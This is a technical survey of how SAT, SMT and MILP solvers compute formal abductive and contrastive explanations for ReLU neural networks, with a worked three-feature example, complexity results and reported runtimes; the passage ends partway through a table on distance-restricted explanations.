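# The scale reached by SAT, SMT and MILP-based explainers of neural networks

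## Formal explanations and how a solver computes one

Formal explainability is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that uses logic and optimisation solvers to prove statements about why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. For example, a solver might prove that if a loan applicant's income and existing debt stay the same, no change to age, address or anything else in the application would reverse the model's refusal. The field took shape in 2018 and 2019 (Marques-Silva, 2024, *Logic-Based Explainability*). Better-known methods such as LIME and SHAP score the importance of each part of the input, but they treat the model as a black box and offer no such guarantee. Proving these statements takes computing time, which for neural networks can rise very steeply with size.

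### Classifiers, features and ReLUs

A classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every input. An input is a list of m features, x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and each feature takes values from its own domain, such as a range of ages in years, a list of colours, or the range from 0 to 1 for a pixel's brightness. F is the set of all inputs that these domains allow. An explanation concerns one input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) and the class c = κ(v) that the classifier assigns to it.

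A neural network computes κ in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. The last layer typically produces one number per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. With two classes, it is enough to compare a single number with a threshold.

The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A ReLU is therefore two linear functions joined at zero. If we knew which side of zero each neuron's sum falls on, the whole network would reduce to a single linear function, and questions about it would be easy to answer. But k neurons whose sums could fall on either side allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a million when k = 20.

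### Features that suffice and features that can change the outcome

A set S of features is a weak abductive explanation, or weak AXp, if holding the features in S at their values in v guarantees the class c whatever the other features do:

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) → κ(x) = c

The set of all features meets this condition trivially, so a weak AXp may be uninformative. An AXp is a weak AXp from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A smallest AXp is an AXp with the fewest features, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose a classifier with three yes/no features outputs yes when x₁ holds, or when x₂ and x₃ both hold. For the input where all three hold, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both AXps, but only {x₁} is a smallest one.

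The companion notion concerns change. A set T of features is a weak contrastive explanation, or weak CXp, if some change confined to T alters the class:

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ T) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

The input x that makes this true is a counterexample to the prediction's stability. A CXp is a weak CXp that stops being one if any feature is removed. An AXp explains why the model predicted this class, while a CXp shows which features could be changed to get another. An AXp must guarantee the prediction for every input that agrees with v on S, whereas a CXp requires only one input as a witness.

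*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses these definitions and lists the other names in use. An AXp is also called a "prime implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason", and a CXp is also called a "necessary reason". A common variant, introduced in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), considers only inputs x within a distance ε of v and leaves both formulas otherwise unchanged.

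### What the solvers decide

Three families of solver do the proving.

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true or proves that no such assignment exists.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides the same question for formulas that may also contain statements from a mathematical theory, such as the linear inequality 2x + y ≤ 1 over the real numbers. For linear arithmetic, it can combine a SAT-style search through the formula's logical structure with the simplex method for the inequalities (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*).

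A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. In doing so, it also determines whether the constraints have any solution.

SMT and MILP solvers can represent a ReLU network directly because each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. If the sum z is at most zero, the output is 0; otherwise, the output is z. A plain SAT solver has only true/false variables, so it cannot express these linear cases over the real numbers.

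### The deletion loop

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) finds an AXp for a neural network with a loop that later tools have kept in some form. The loop starts with every feature fixed at its value in v, which is always a weak AXp. It then frees the features one at a time, making a verifier call after each. In this call, the solver takes a description of the network and searches for an input that matches v on the features still fixed but gets a class other than c. If the solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, the loop fixes the feature again. If the solver proves that none exists, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form an AXp.

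One pass over the features is enough because the guarantee is monotone. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a weak AXp remains a weak AXp when more features are fixed. If freeing x₁ produces a counterexample while most other features are still fixed, the same counterexample remains valid when fewer are fixed, so x₁ does not need to be tested again. The algorithm therefore makes m solver calls for m features, rather than searching through all 2ᵐ subsets.

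### A worked example

Take three features with values in [0, 1] and the network

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃ − x₂)

with one hidden layer of two ReLUs. The class is positive when f exceeds 0 and negative otherwise. At the input v = (1, 1, 0) the two terms are ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−1) = 0, so f = 2 and the class is positive. The table follows the deletion loop through the features in two different orders.

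| Order | Free in this call | Still fixed | f in this call | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 2x₁ | (0, 1, 0), f = 0 | fix x₁ again |
| | x₂ | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 1 + x₂ | none, f ≥ 1 | x₂ stays free |
| | x₂, x₃ | x₁ = 1 | 1 + x₂ − ReLU(x₃ − x₂) | (1, 0, 1), f = 0 | fix x₃ again |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | x₃ | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2 | none, f = 2 | x₃ stays free |
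| | x₂, x₃ | x₁ = 1 | 1 + x₂ − ReLU(x₃ − x₂) | (1, 0, 1), f = 0 | fix x₂ again |
| | x₁, x₃ | x₂ = 1 | 2x₁ | (0, 1, 0), f = 0 | fix x₁ again |

The order x₁, x₂, x₃ leaves x₁ and x₃ fixed, so the AXp is {x₁, x₃}. The order x₃, x₂, x₁ yields {x₁, x₂}. Both are correct, because the output cannot fall below 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and it stays at 2 when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Only the call that frees x₂ and x₃ together requires the solver to consider cases, because in every other call the sign of each sum is fixed over the allowed range. In this call, x₃ − x₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If it is zero or negative, the second ReLU is off and f = 1 + x₂, which is at least 1. If it is positive, the ReLU is on and f = 1 + 2x₂ − x₃, which reaches 0 only at x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. A verifier that examined only the first case, or that sampled inputs at random, would almost certainly miss this point and wrongly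 report {x₁} as sufficient.

The traversal order also matters in practice. In their 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the resulting AXps kept the bottom part of the image. These AXps are valid proofs but of little help to a person looking at a digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave different AXps for the same images and network.

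### AXps and CXps determine each other

The counterexamples in the table also give the CXps. The input (0, 1, 0) differs from v only in x₁, so {x₁} is a CXp. The input (1, 0, 1) differs in x₂ and x₃, and the table shows that freeing either one alone does not change the class, so {x₂, x₃} is also a CXp. There are no others, because every other set that can change the class contains one of these two.

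A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one feature with each of them. To hit both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, a set must contain x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃. The minimal sets that do so are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, which are the two AXps. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both AXps are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

This duality holds for every classifier. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established it for explanations of predictions, building on a result about diagnosing faulty systems that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces to Raymond Reiter. If a set S shares no feature with some CXp, then fixing S leaves every feature of that CXp free, so the class can change and S is not a weak AXp. If S hits every CXp, meaning it contains at least one feature from each, then the free features contain no complete CXp, so the class cannot change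 and S is a weak AXp. The weak AXps are therefore exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the minimal ones are the AXps.

A smallest AXp is a hitting set with the fewest features, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes. Collecting CXps and then finding a smallest set that hits them often takes less computation than searching for a smallest AXp directly. In the example, both AXps have two features, so both are smallest.

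### How hard the calls are

The loop makes few calls, but each can take a very long time. Complexity theory describes the worst case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Can the prediction change?" is in NP because a single run of the network checks a proposed counterexample. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, including SAT. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. The opposite question, whether the prediction cannot change and the fixed features therefore form a weak AXp, is in coNP, the class in which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies this question as coNP-complete for ReLU networks with yes/no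 features, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

A construction in Bollig's notes shows where the hardness comes from. For a clause "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. A network that sums one such term for each clause of a formula outputs the number of clauses that hold. Anyone who could quickly tell whether this output can reach the total number of clauses could quickly solve SAT.

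Worst-case hardness remains even when a network is shallow or has few inputs. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, which is the shape of the worked example. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem stays hard on any region of inputs that contains an open set, even a tiny box around v. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output can equal zero is NP-complete for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and layers only four neurons wide, so all the difficulty in such networks has to come from depth.

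A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)·d) regions, on each of which it is linear. A brute-force method can go through them all, but this bound grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method does essentially better in the worst case, provided the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (the widespread conjecture that SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential).

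These theorems describe the worst case over all possible networks. Marques-Silva objects to using them to judge what is feasible in practice, and cites the simplex method and SAT solvers, which routinely handle problems that are intractable in theory. The objection is fair, but experiments on trained networks have to show how far it holds. He also concedes that medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge for formal explanation since 2019.

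*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some networks stay hard to verify after random noise is added to every weight, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. This counts against the suspicion that the hard cases depend on weights tuned to exact values, which training would never produce. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify, as Soltanalian acknowledges.

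Finding a smallest AXp is harder still. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features that, when fixed, keeps the class the same for all values of the others. Checking one candidate set is itself coNP-complete. Problems that ask whether something exists that meets a condition for all values make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A solver for them would have to guess a set and then call an NP solver to check it. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest AXp is complete for this class when the features are yes/no values. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extended the result to continuous features in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They also showed that, with n features, it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard to come within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size. Finding a smallest CXp, the fewest yes/no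 features whose change flips the class, is only NP-complete.

### Three quantities to watch

Given the deletion loop and the time its calls take, three numbers describe the scale a formal explainer reaches. The number of ReLUs determines how many cases a single call may involve. The number of features sets the number of calls and enlarges the space each call must cover. The time per explanation is the total time of all the calls.

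In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested solvers on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On tables with 9 to 32 features, a MILP solver usually found an AXp in a fraction of a second. On images of 784 pixels, with 15 or 20 neurons, it took 52.86 seconds on average. That is about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 solver calls, so most of the extra time came from having more features to test. The SMT solvers explained none of the images within an hour, and no solver found a smallest AXp for any image in that time.

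Eight years later Ignatiev and colleagues ran a MILP-based explainer on networks with between 7 and 60 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. They were testing a new type of counterfactual explanation, not how large a network the explainer could handle. Computing a CXp and then an AXp for the changed input took 0.31 seconds on average, but the median was 0.076 seconds and the slowest case took 27.7 seconds. Times varied so widely, even with the same number of neurons, that the average is a poor guide to the longest time.

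## Encoding the whole network in SAT, SMT or MILP

The most direct way to run the deletion loop is to give the solver the entire network as constraints and let every freed feature take any value in its domain. A freed pixel, for example, can take any value from black to white. The resulting AXp therefore holds even for inputs that look nothing like real data, a very strong guarantee that makes the verifier calls hard.

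### One neuron as linear constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues used a MILP encoding that Fischetti and Jo had recently proposed. A layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights A, adds constants b and applies the ReLU. The encoding writes this as

Ax + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

where y is the layer's output and s absorbs the negative part of the sum. Each neuron i also gets a binary variable zᵢ and two conditions:

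zᵢ = 1 → yᵢ ≤ 0

zᵢ = 0 → sᵢ ≤ 0

The first neuron of the earlier worked example has the sum 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, so its constraint is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 = y − s. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the sum is 2. Setting z = 0 forces s to zero and gives y = 2, the correct output. Setting z = 1 would force y to zero and require s = −2, which the constraint s ≥ 0 rules out. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 the sum is −1, and only z = 1 works, with y = 0 and s = 1. Without z, the solver could also satisfy the equation at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with y = 7 and s = 5, and the encoded network could then output almost anything.

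An encoding of several layers uses the outputs y of each layer as the inputs x of the next. A verifier call adds the range of every feature, an equation xᵢ = vᵢ for each fixed feature, and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as c. Freeing a feature removes only its equation from the model. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, but the encoding can leave it out because it does not change which score is largest.

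### Why indicator constraints avoid large constants

The two conditions on z are "indicator constraints", which modern MILP solvers accept directly. The older approach turns them into ordinary inequalities with a large constant M:

y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ Mz

The first inequality forces y to zero if z = 1 and requires only y ≤ M if z = 0. The second case adds no restriction as long as y can never exceed M. If M is too small, the encoding excludes values the network can actually produce, and the resulting "proof" can be wrong.

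A constant that is too large slows the search. A MILP solver first lets z take fractional values, because the resulting linear problem is easy to solve, and uses the solution to discard cases. Suppose x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, so the neuron's sum and true output are both 0. With M = 1,000, the solver can set z = 0.5 and y = s = 500, so the linear problem gives almost no information about the neuron. The sum always lies between −1 and 2, so the tight constants are 2 for y and 1 for s. With those, y cannot exceed 2/3 for the same inputs.

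Finding tight constants requires computing the range of every neuron. Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints to avoid this step. However, an indicator constraint does little until the solver has chosen a value for z, unless the solver computes bounds itself.

### The first results on neural networks

The 2018 experiments, published at AAAI 2019, covered 12 tables of 164 to 691 rows, each with a one-hidden-layer network of at most 20 neurons. Each solver had 1,800 seconds to explain every row of a table on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The MILP solver was CPLEX, and the SMT solver was Yices2, the best of four in a preliminary trial. Times are in seconds per AXp.

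| Table | Features | Average AXp size | MILP average | MILP slowest | SMT average | SMT slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 60.74 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.2 | 0.34 | 1.02 | not finished | not finished |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 2.69 | 37.38 |
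| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 | 2.75 | 5.08 | 22.21 |

Across all 12 tables, MILP averaged between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that it consistently beat SMT, although SMT was slightly faster on average for voting and heart-statlog. The difference was larger in the slowest cases. SMT needed a minute for one row of a 13-feature table, whereas MILP never took more than three seconds on any table. This is probably partly because SMT solvers for linear real arithmetic calculate with exact fractions, while CPLEX rounds. A MILP result is therefore a proof only up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

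The AXps kept about 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some rows. Their size depends on the network as well as the data. For one member of the US Congress with 16 recorded votes, four separately trained networks gave AXps of three to five votes.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and each network only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. On this task, MILP averaged 52.86 seconds and SMT found no AXp within an hour. An AXp kept 63.92% of the pixels on average, or about 500 of the 784, which is a lot for a person to read as an explanation.

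Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster solvers built for neural networks but did not test them. The deletion loop adds and removes constraints between calls, and they wanted a solver that could do this without starting over.

### Why wide input ranges are hard

A neuron needs its binary variable z only if its sum can be either positive or negative. If both features of 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 are free, the sum ranges from −1 to 2 and the solver must consider both cases. If x₁ is fixed at 1, the sum ranges from 1 to 2, so the ReLU is always on and the constraints reduce to y = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, without z.

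In a first hidden layer with inputs in [0, 1], a neuron's lowest possible sum is the fixed part plus all the negative weights of the freed features, and its highest is the fixed part plus all their positive weights. With hundreds of freed pixels, the negative weights and the positive weights each tend to add up to a large total. The fixed part rarely outweighs either total, so the ReLU could usually be active or inactive. The wide ranges carry over to later layers.

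Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, measured how rarely this happens. They used a MILP solver to compute tight ranges for every neuron with all features free. On three MNIST networks, these ranges showed none of the ReLUs to be always on or always off. On smaller inputs, the share was no more than 23.25%. Better bounds cannot help much here, because most of these neurons are on for some inputs in the domain and off for others.

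The calls also get harder as the deletion loop runs. Early calls are easy because nearly every feature is still fixed. Each feature the loop leaves free widens the ranges in all later calls.

### Interval bounds before the solver

Gomes and colleagues avoid some MILP solver calls by first propagating intervals through the network, a method known as Box. Each fixed feature starts as a single value and each freed feature as its whole range. Each layer then scales and adds the intervals, and the ReLU clips them at zero. If the lower bound on the score of class c exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the feature being tested can stay free without a solver call.

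The worked example has a single output, f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃ − x₂), which has to stay positive. If the loop frees only x₃ at v = (1, 1, 0), the first sum is 2 and the second lies between −1 and 0, so the intervals give f = 2 and prove that f stays positive. If x₂ and x₃ are both free, the first ReLU outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The intervals then only place f between 0 and 2, which does not prove that it stays positive, so the solver has to check this case.

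Intervals can also fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe, because they treat neurons that share an input as if they were independent. In a small example network from Gomes and colleagues, the method gives an upper bound of 1.7 for an output whose true maximum is 1.4. The explainer therefore sends every inconclusive result to the MILP solver, and it returns exactly the same AXps as the 2018 method. The intervals still help in these calls by supplying tighter constants and removing the binary variable for any ReLU whose state they determine.

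The published times are totals over 21 inputs for Sonar, 180 for Digits and 20 for MNIST. The table shows each total divided by the number of inputs, in seconds per AXp. All the experiments ran on a laptop.

| Data (features) | Layers × neurons | 2018 method (s) | With intervals (s) | ReLUs settled before the loop | ReLUs settled during the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (60) | 8 × 12 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 8% | 48% |
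| Digits (64) | 3 × 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0% | 52% |
| Digits (64) | 6 × 12 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 6% | 67% |
| MNIST (784) | 4 × 8 | 73 | 122 | 0% | 61% |
| MNIST (784) | 4 × 10 | 263 | 145 | 0% | 63% |
| MNIST (784) | 6 × 8 | 459 | 126 | 0% | 59% |

On full input ranges, the 2018 method took more than six times as long on MNIST when the network went from four layers of eight neurons to six layers of eight. With intervals, the time stayed nearly constant across the three MNIST networks. Intervals reduced the time most on Digits with six layers of 12 neurons, by 89%. On small networks, the extra interval work can take more time than it saves, as it did for MNIST with four layers of eight neurons.

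Gomes and colleagues attribute the savings to the solver's total time, which fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 on the six-layer MNIST network. If that is right, almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds went into interval passes and rewriting constraints, and better engineering could reduce that time. But the reported solver time is 0.13 seconds for all three MNIST networks, and between 0.56 and 0.58 seconds for all four Digits networks, whatever their size. These figures may therefore leave out some of the solver's work, so the total time is the safer measure.

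These networks are still very small. Gomes and colleagues say they kept to small and medium networks because MILP solving is computationally demanding, and their largest MNIST network has fewer than 50 neurons. Explaining one image still takes about two minutes. *Slice and Explain* (2026) starts from the same 2018 procedure and adds "domain slicing".

### Binarized networks as SAT formulas

Another way to make the problem easier is to change the network. In a binarized neural network, every weight and activation is either −1 or +1, so a Boolean formula can describe the whole computation and a plain SAT solver can reason about it.

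Suppose a neuron has weights +1, −1 and +1 and outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.4. Each of the three terms is −1 or +1, so their sum is a whole number and rounding the threshold up to 1 doesn't change the output. The condition then holds exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is +1", "x₂ is −1" and "x₃ is +1" are true. Real-valued constants and the normalisation step that these networks use only shift the threshold. Each neuron thus becomes a counting condition, which standard methods can translate into clauses.

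Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), encoded networks of this kind with three hidden blocks, an output block and about 25 neurons per layer. The formulas had 21,000 variables and 80,000 clauses for loan data, 50,000 and 202,000 for census data, and 75,000 and 290,000 for data on released prisoners. A network of roughly a hundred neurons becomes a formula with tens of thousands of variables, but size alone does not put it beyond a SAT solver.

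Narodytska and colleagues used the formulas to check Anchor rather than to compute AXps. Anchor is a popular explainer that samples inputs to find a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. It estimated that its rules held for about 99% of matching inputs. Narodytska and colleagues estimated the true share with a program that approximately counts the solutions of a formula. On average the two figures differed by 0.13 for the loans, 0.25 for the prisoners and 0.34 for the census data. When they considered only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the gap for the census data shrank to 0.20. These gaps show why a formal check is useful, but the results reveal little about speed because the paper reports no runtimes.

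Computing explanations with SAT can be slower than with SMT, even for a purely binary network. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) computes AXps for networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent at each time step. The SAT version took hours, so the experiments also used an SMT version, which ran in seconds. The difference may be because counting conditions are compact as linear inequalities but require many clauses in SAT.

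### Compiling the network into a circuit

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) do the heavy computation once, before anyone asks for an explanation. Their networks have yes/no inputs and neurons that output 0 or 1, though the weights can be real numbers. They first turn each neuron into a decision diagram, a chart that tests one input at a time and ends in 0 or 1. They then connect these diagrams and compile the result into a type of logical circuit called a sentential decision diagram. Some questions that are hard to answer for an ordinary circuit, such as whether any input yields a given output, take time proportional to the circuit's size when it is in this form.

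However, the circuit can become very large. In the worst case, the diagram for one neuron with n inputs has about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights are integers, its size is at most proportional to n times W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Scaling and truncating decimal weights turns them into integers, but each extra digit of precision multiplies W by about ten.

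Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that took all 256 pixels of a 16 × 16 image and distinguished the digits 0 and 1. One digit of precision was enough for about 97.8% accuracy, and two gave 98.6%. With five digits of precision, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

Shi and colleagues also compiled whole convolutional networks for these images. One layer reduced the 256 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid, a second reduced that to a 3 × 3 grid, and a single neuron gave the answer. Each convolutional neuron took input from only a small patch, which kept its diagram small enough to compile exactly. The network for 0 and 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two networks for 1 and 2 that differed only in their random starting weights produced circuits of 1,298 and 203 nodes, so the number of neurons alone does not determine circuit size. They do not report compilation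 times for these circuits.

For one image of a 0, the smallest AXp consisted of three white pixels. Shi and colleagues filled in the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0, as the AXp guarantees. The proof is correct, but because the domain is unrestricted, it also covers images that nobody would call a 0. It shows a weakness of the network as much as a reason for its decision.

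Shi and colleagues themselves consider SAT solving inherently more scalable than compilation. But a compiled circuit can answer questions that a single SAT call cannot, such as how many pixels one must flip, on average over all possible images, to change the class.

### Regions of input space from one SMT call

The deletion loop makes one call per feature, so an image requires many calls. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) needs only one call, but its explanation is a formula rather than a list of fixed features. The formula describes a region around v in which the class never changes.

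The method uses Craig interpolation. Let P be the statement that x equals v, and let Q be the statement that x lies in the input domain and the network assigns it a class other than c. P and Q contradict each other because the class of v is c. A suitable SMT solver can extract a third formula I, the interpolant, from its proof of this contradiction. The interpolant has three properties. P implies I, so v lies in the region that I defines. I contradicts Q, so every input in that region has class c. I contains only variables that P and Q share, which are the input features.

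In the worked example, one valid interpolant is

2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₃ ≤ x₂

Under these conditions the first ReLU is positive and the second is zero, so f must be positive. The region contains everything that the two AXps {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₂} cover, and it also shows how the features depend on one another. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (2026), treat AXps as a special case of such regions, in which some features are fixed to one value and the others are unrestricted.

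Labbaf and colleagues tested three networks:

- For heart-attack risk, with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons, an explanation took about 0.04 seconds.
- For obesity levels, with 15 features and hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.
- For MNIST, with 784 features and one hidden layer of 200 neurons, it took 9 to 11 seconds.

The MNIST network has at least ten times as many hidden neurons as the 2018 networks, and an explanation takes about a fifth of the time, although on a much more powerful machine. But the explanation does not have to be minimal, which matters a great deal. Of the five interpolation algorithms tested, one returned v for every input. Another produced formulas with 67,000 inequalities on average for MNIST, while the other three averaged 209.

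Removing redundant parts requires the computation that the single call avoided. On the heart-attack network, reducing one algorithm's formulas until nothing more could be removed shortened them from 51 inequalities to about four, but raised the average time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. On MNIST, even a faster reduction that could leave redundant parts did not finish 50 images in two hours for any algorithm that had returned more than v itself.

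Labbaf and colleagues also compared how their tool and VeriX handle larger problems. VeriX is an AXp tool built on a specialised neural-network verifier. They first enlarged the digits from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, using two hidden layers of 50 neurons. VeriX's runtime rose steeply because it makes a call for every pixel. Their own tool uses interpolation and makes a single call, so its runtime stayed fairly stable. They then increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, which slowed VeriX moderately and their own tool much more.

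### Fixing neurons as well as features

The single call fixes every feature at its value in v, so one run of the network would settle every ReLU. Depth still makes the call difficult for a general SMT solver, because the solver tries on and off cases according to general rules instead of running the network from front to back. In a deep network, it can go through many wrong combinations before it finds the contradiction.

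*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to give the solver the missing information. "Guiding" keeps the full encoding but tells the solver to start with the case of each ReLU that occurs at v. The solver may still try the other case, so the result is just as valid. "Fixing" removes the other case and adds the neuron's state at v as a condition of the explanation.

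In the worked example, the first ReLU is on at v and the second is off. Fixing both reduces the network to f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₃ ≤ x₂. This gives the same region as before and leaves no ReLU cases for the solver to consider. But the region excludes inputs such as (1, 0.5, 0.8), where the second ReLU is on and f = 1.2 is still positive. A third variant, "hybrid", is meant to limit this loss. It searches for a nearby input with a different class and fixes only the neurons that have the same state for both inputs.

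Kolárik and colleagues explained 100 inputs for each data set. The image networks had up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 700 ReLUs, and up to 3,072 input values (for colour images from CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign collection). The time limit per explanation was 10 minutes, or 15 for the traffic signs. The 2025 method already timed out on every input in networks of at most four layers. Guiding alone improved on it substantially. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the traffic signs and the medical tables but had timeouts on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest. Kolárik and colleagues plotted only average runtimes and counted each timeout as twice the limit, so their results do not give a typical time per image.

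These 700 ReLUs are not directly comparable with the 15 or 20 of 2018, because the tasks differ. An AXp lets the free features range over their whole domains, where many ReLUs can switch. Fixing all the neurons restricts the explanation to inputs that leave every ReLU in the same state as at v. The network is a single linear function on that region, so the explanation no longer covers the exponential number of cases.

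The loss may be smaller in practice. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every region that Kolárik and colleagues obtained with guiding lay inside the one they obtained by fixing all the neurons. They suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler constraints. The comparison covers only the regions the algorithms returned, which may be much smaller than the largest region the full network allows, and the networks had only 13 inputs.

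Wide layers also remain a problem. With 200 neurons per layer, several variants timed out at some depths, although fixing every neuron still worked well for the traffic signs. The formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, while a VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes. Nobody can read a formula that large, but a program can extract something simpler from it, such as the darkest version of a digit that the guarantee still covers. For MNIST, this extraction took a few seconds.

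## Limiting input changes so that robustness verifiers can be used

When a freed pixel can take any value from black to white, the solver can't determine in advance whether nearly every ReLU is active or inactive. Explainers became faster on larger networks by limiting each freed feature to within ε of its value in v, which gives up part of the guarantee. Each call in the deletion loop then checks whether changing the freed features within this limit can alter the class. Apart from the fixed features, this is the standard adversarial robustness problem, for which specialised verifiers already existed.

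### The distance-restricted AXp

Huang and Marques-Silva gave the general definition in 2023. A set S is a distance-restricted weak AXp if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = c

and a distance-restricted AXp if, in addition, no feature can be removed from it. The usual measure of distance ‖x − v‖ is the largest change to any single feature. Each freed feature then ranges from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, whatever the others do, as long as it stays in its domain. If ‖x − v‖ instead counts how many features changed, setting ε = m brings back the unrestricted AXp. The deletion loop and the duality between AXps and CXps work as before.

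The idea is slightly older than this definition. La Malfa and others bounded the changes to words in a text in 2021, and *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) did the same for pixels. The bounded version is now common enough that *FAME* (2026) simply calls it an AXp.

The bound changes the answer in the three-feature example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃ − x₂) at v = (1, 1, 0). All features lie in [0, 1], so x₁ and x₂ can only fall and x₃ can only rise. Take ε = 0.8 and the order x₁, x₂, x₃:

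- Freeing x₁ gives f = 2x₁, which is at least 0.4, so x₁ stays free.
- Freeing x₂ as well allows the input (0.2, 0.2, 0), where both ReLUs output 0 and f = 0. The loop fixes x₂ again.
- Freeing x₃ has no effect while x₂ = 1, because the second ReLU is always off. It stays free.

The AXp is {x₂}, whereas the same order gave {x₁, x₃} without a bound. At ε = 0.5, f stays at least 0.5 even with all three features free, so the AXp is empty. The table lists all the explanations for each range of ε.

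| ε | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | none | the empty set |
| from 0.6 to just below 2/3 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |
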